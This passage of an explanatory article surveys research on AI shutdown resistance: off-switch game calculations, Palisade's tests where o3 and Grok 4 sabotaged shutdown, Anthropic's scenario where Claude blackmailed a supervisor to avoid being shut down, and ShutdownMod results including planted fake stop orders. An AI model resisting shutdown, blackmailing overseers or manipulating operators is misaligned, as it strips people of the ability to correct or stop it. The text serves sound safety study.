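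The system would also act as if nobody would ever press the button. In one example, it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Because it assumes the button will stay unpressed, it then counts only heads and values this plan at 10, so it arranges its own shutdown on tails. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five requirements, and they left the problem open.

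### A robot that gains from a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person wants. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

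If π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, the robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of letting the human decide, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off.

Say the action is worth +2 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1. If the robot simply acts, it can expect

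0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5.

If it waits for a human who makes no mistakes, the bad action never happens, and it can expect

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

The robot therefore gains 0.3 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never loses by deferring to a rational human, and always gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p* in either case, good actions go ahead with probability 1 − *p* and bad ones with probability *p*, so waiting is worth

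1.8 × (1 − *p*) − 0.3 × *p* = 1.8 − 2.1*p*.

This exceeds 1.5 only if *p* is below 0.3 / 2.1, or about 14%. If the human errs one time in five, waiting is worth 1.38, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently, with mistakes more likely when little is at stake, but they find the same trade-off. They give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

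A more confident robot also has less incentive to defer, even if its confidence is misplaced. If it puts the chance that its action is good at 0.99 instead of 0.9, it will tolerate an error rate of only about 1.5%. A designer could make the robot less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

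### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely.

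| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code on the new version and refuse it on the old one, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best joint plan therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

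In some of these games, giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less, so it isn't a reliable solution. This is a problem for custodians, who often know little about what a model is doing. AIGovTool's custodian, for instance, sees a count of queries but not their content.

### Putting obedience first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no system that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment where it can shut itself down or tamper with its own reward, and where it earns some reward even in situations that people consider catastrophic.

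Nayebi proposes giving the system five separate goals in strict order: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. In the earlier example, such a robot would wait even for a human who is wrong half the time. Waiting would then be worth 0.75 instead of 1.5, so obeying would halve the value of the robot's work.

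The guarantee still holds with small errors in training, but its limit on the probability of failure rises with the size of those errors. Someone still has to train a model to learn the five goals accurately, including in situations its training didn't cover. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary system modified by an attacker will ever disobey, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. A custodian who fears such an attack therefore has good reason to keep a switch that works regardless of the model's goals.

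Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. Some philosophers doubt that the problem is this hard. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may want to continue until someone asks it to stop and then want to stop, much as a dog drops something disgusting on command. An urgent request is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous. The reply is fair if the agent cares about what people want, which is also the crucial assumption in the off-switch game.

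Thorstad also warns that training agents not to resist shutdown can make them much less effective. One proposal trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. In a simple game where an agent collects coins and can extend play from two steps to five, a neutral agent chooses at random between the short and long games, even if the long one offers a hundred times as many coins.

### Palisade's maths test

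Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems and told each model partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if the model still answered later problems. In an early test in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

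Thorstad describes a fuller version with thirteen models, published in 2026 by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers added that the shutdown mattered more than the unfinished task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when they told it that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

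News Ghana reports that Grok 4's resistance rose to 97% when the order to comply was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Models are supposed to give these instructions more weight than users' messages, and a company deploying a hosted model would naturally put its shutdown rules there.

News coverage made the problem look more widespread than it was. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* groups Grok 4 and o3 as models that resisted even under clarified instructions, although under the first explicit instruction Grok 4's resistance rate was 72% and o3's was 2%. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models may be evidence against widespread resistance, and adds that the test involved a single harmless task.

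### Were the instructions ambiguous?

A model told to solve every problem and also to accept a shutdown cannot obey both orders. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, suspected that this conflict caused the resistance. Their team at Google DeepMind built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of five conditions. They counted even a brief look around before complying as a failure, which is a stricter standard than Palisade's.

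| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Some of Gemini's earlier failures were mistaken attempts to comply, in which the model did nothing because its reasoning treated inaction as the way to accept the shutdown. In others, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. This possibility appeared in 33% of failures without an advance instruction and 89% of failures with one.

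The results are strong evidence that an innate survival drive did not cause the resistance in this test, but they don't show that clear instructions always work. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's own clarified wording, it was less effective than theirs, so the outcome depends heavily on phrasing. Even 1,000 successes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

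Critics replied in the comments that the theory doesn't depend on a survival drive. A model that resists shutdown so it can finish its task is doing what Soares and colleagues predicted for almost any goal. A defender of the post answered that a goal set by the user is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because a sentence in the instructions can override the user's goal. This is reassuring only if operators anticipate the conflict and write that sentence.

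One of the commenters also quoted an Anthropic experiment whose results are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In the original scenario, which Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 found fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In the variant the commenter quoted, the models had no explicit goal and their replacement had the same priorities, but most still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a wish to survive, poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

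### Seven models and 63,000 requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test on newer models. It took records of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop partway through, and asked a model to respond. It tested seven models on 150 records, with six kinds of request at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two-thirds of the records came from agents attempting the standard programming tests SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents.

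The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their trusted operator. They failed to stop in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In a smaller experiment without signatures, each model responded to 300 requests on each of the two programming tests. Biyani and colleagues also planted 32 fake orders per model in files and data that the agent read while working. The correct response to these orders was to carry on. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

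| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

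When shutdown requests are unsigned, a model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey an impostor. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request but stopped for most of the fake ones, so anyone able to put text in front of it could halt its work. Claude Fable 5 almost never obeyed fake requests, but it ignored almost a quarter of the real ones until it had a way to check them.

The off-switch game gives one reason why a signature check should help. If an attacker sends a fake order to stop in a share *f* of cases, whatever the action is worth, a robot that obeys every order can expect 1.8 × (1 − *f*) from the action worth 1.5 on average, or 1.8 under a perfect veto. Obeying every order is then better than ignoring them all only while *f* is below one-sixth. A robot that can recognise fake orders can ignore them and keep the full 1.8. Nobody has shown that language models make this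 calculation, but the check reduced failures on Terminal-Bench for six of the seven models. DeepSeek's failures rose slightly, which could be chance.

The game doesn't explain why some agents verified a request and then kept working. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the software had confirmed the signature. These agents behave more like the task-maximising systems in *Corrigibility*, and they often gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't submitted a completed fix. In another test, it received a budget warning that included an order to stop and treated it as a reason to hurry. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, however, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, so not every recorded failure was real resistance.

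In the tests without signatures, 77% of the agents that failed to stop continued the task without refusing or asking for more time. Such failures would be easy to miss, so an operator who sends a stop request should check whether the work has stopped rather than rely on alerts triggered by refusals.

Grok 4.6's low failure rates cannot be compared directly with Grok 4's much higher ones in Palisade's experiment, because the two tests measure different things. Palisade gave models an opportunity to interfere with the shutdown, whereas Biyani and colleagues blocked every command that an agent issued for its task and recorded only its response to the shutdown request. They also had other models judge how artificial the tests looked. These models easily recognised the programming tests as evaluations, but on average they rated the SWE-chat tests about as likely to be evaluations as transcripts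 of real use. The SWE-chat results are probably the better guide to ordinary work, although they cover only programming.

### A willing model and a working switch

In these tests, a model could reply that it was stopping without any program ending. Qwen 3.8 ignored nearly half of the unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench. If a custodian withholds approval from an enclave, however, the model loses the use of its chips and stops answering whether or not it would have agreed.

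An external switch still depends on people, software and monitoring that a model may be able to influence. In Anthropic's scenario, the model threatened the supervisor who had the power to shut it down. Guillotine divides the decision among several administrators, so a model would have to win over more people. The software is at risk if it runs on a computer the model can control, as the shutdown mechanism did in Palisade's test.

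Monitoring may be the weakest of the three, because a custodian who sees nothing wrong has no reason to use the switch. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score in their tests. A low rate of resistance in these tests therefore doesn't justify letting an agent write the only log of its own actions.

A model's willingness to stop is still useful, because a cooperative model can put its work in order first. An operator who trusts the model could send it a signed request, give it 30 seconds to do so, and then cut it off regardless of its answer.

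A model's willingness to be switched off doesn't help if nobody can give the order. If a company closes and leaves an agent running on a prepaid account, the agent may be ready to stop, but nobody will ask it to. A stolen copy of a model, beyond the custodian's reach, may be just as obedient, but the thief writes its instructions and decides whose signature it should trust, so it will stop when the thief tells it to and ignore the custodian.
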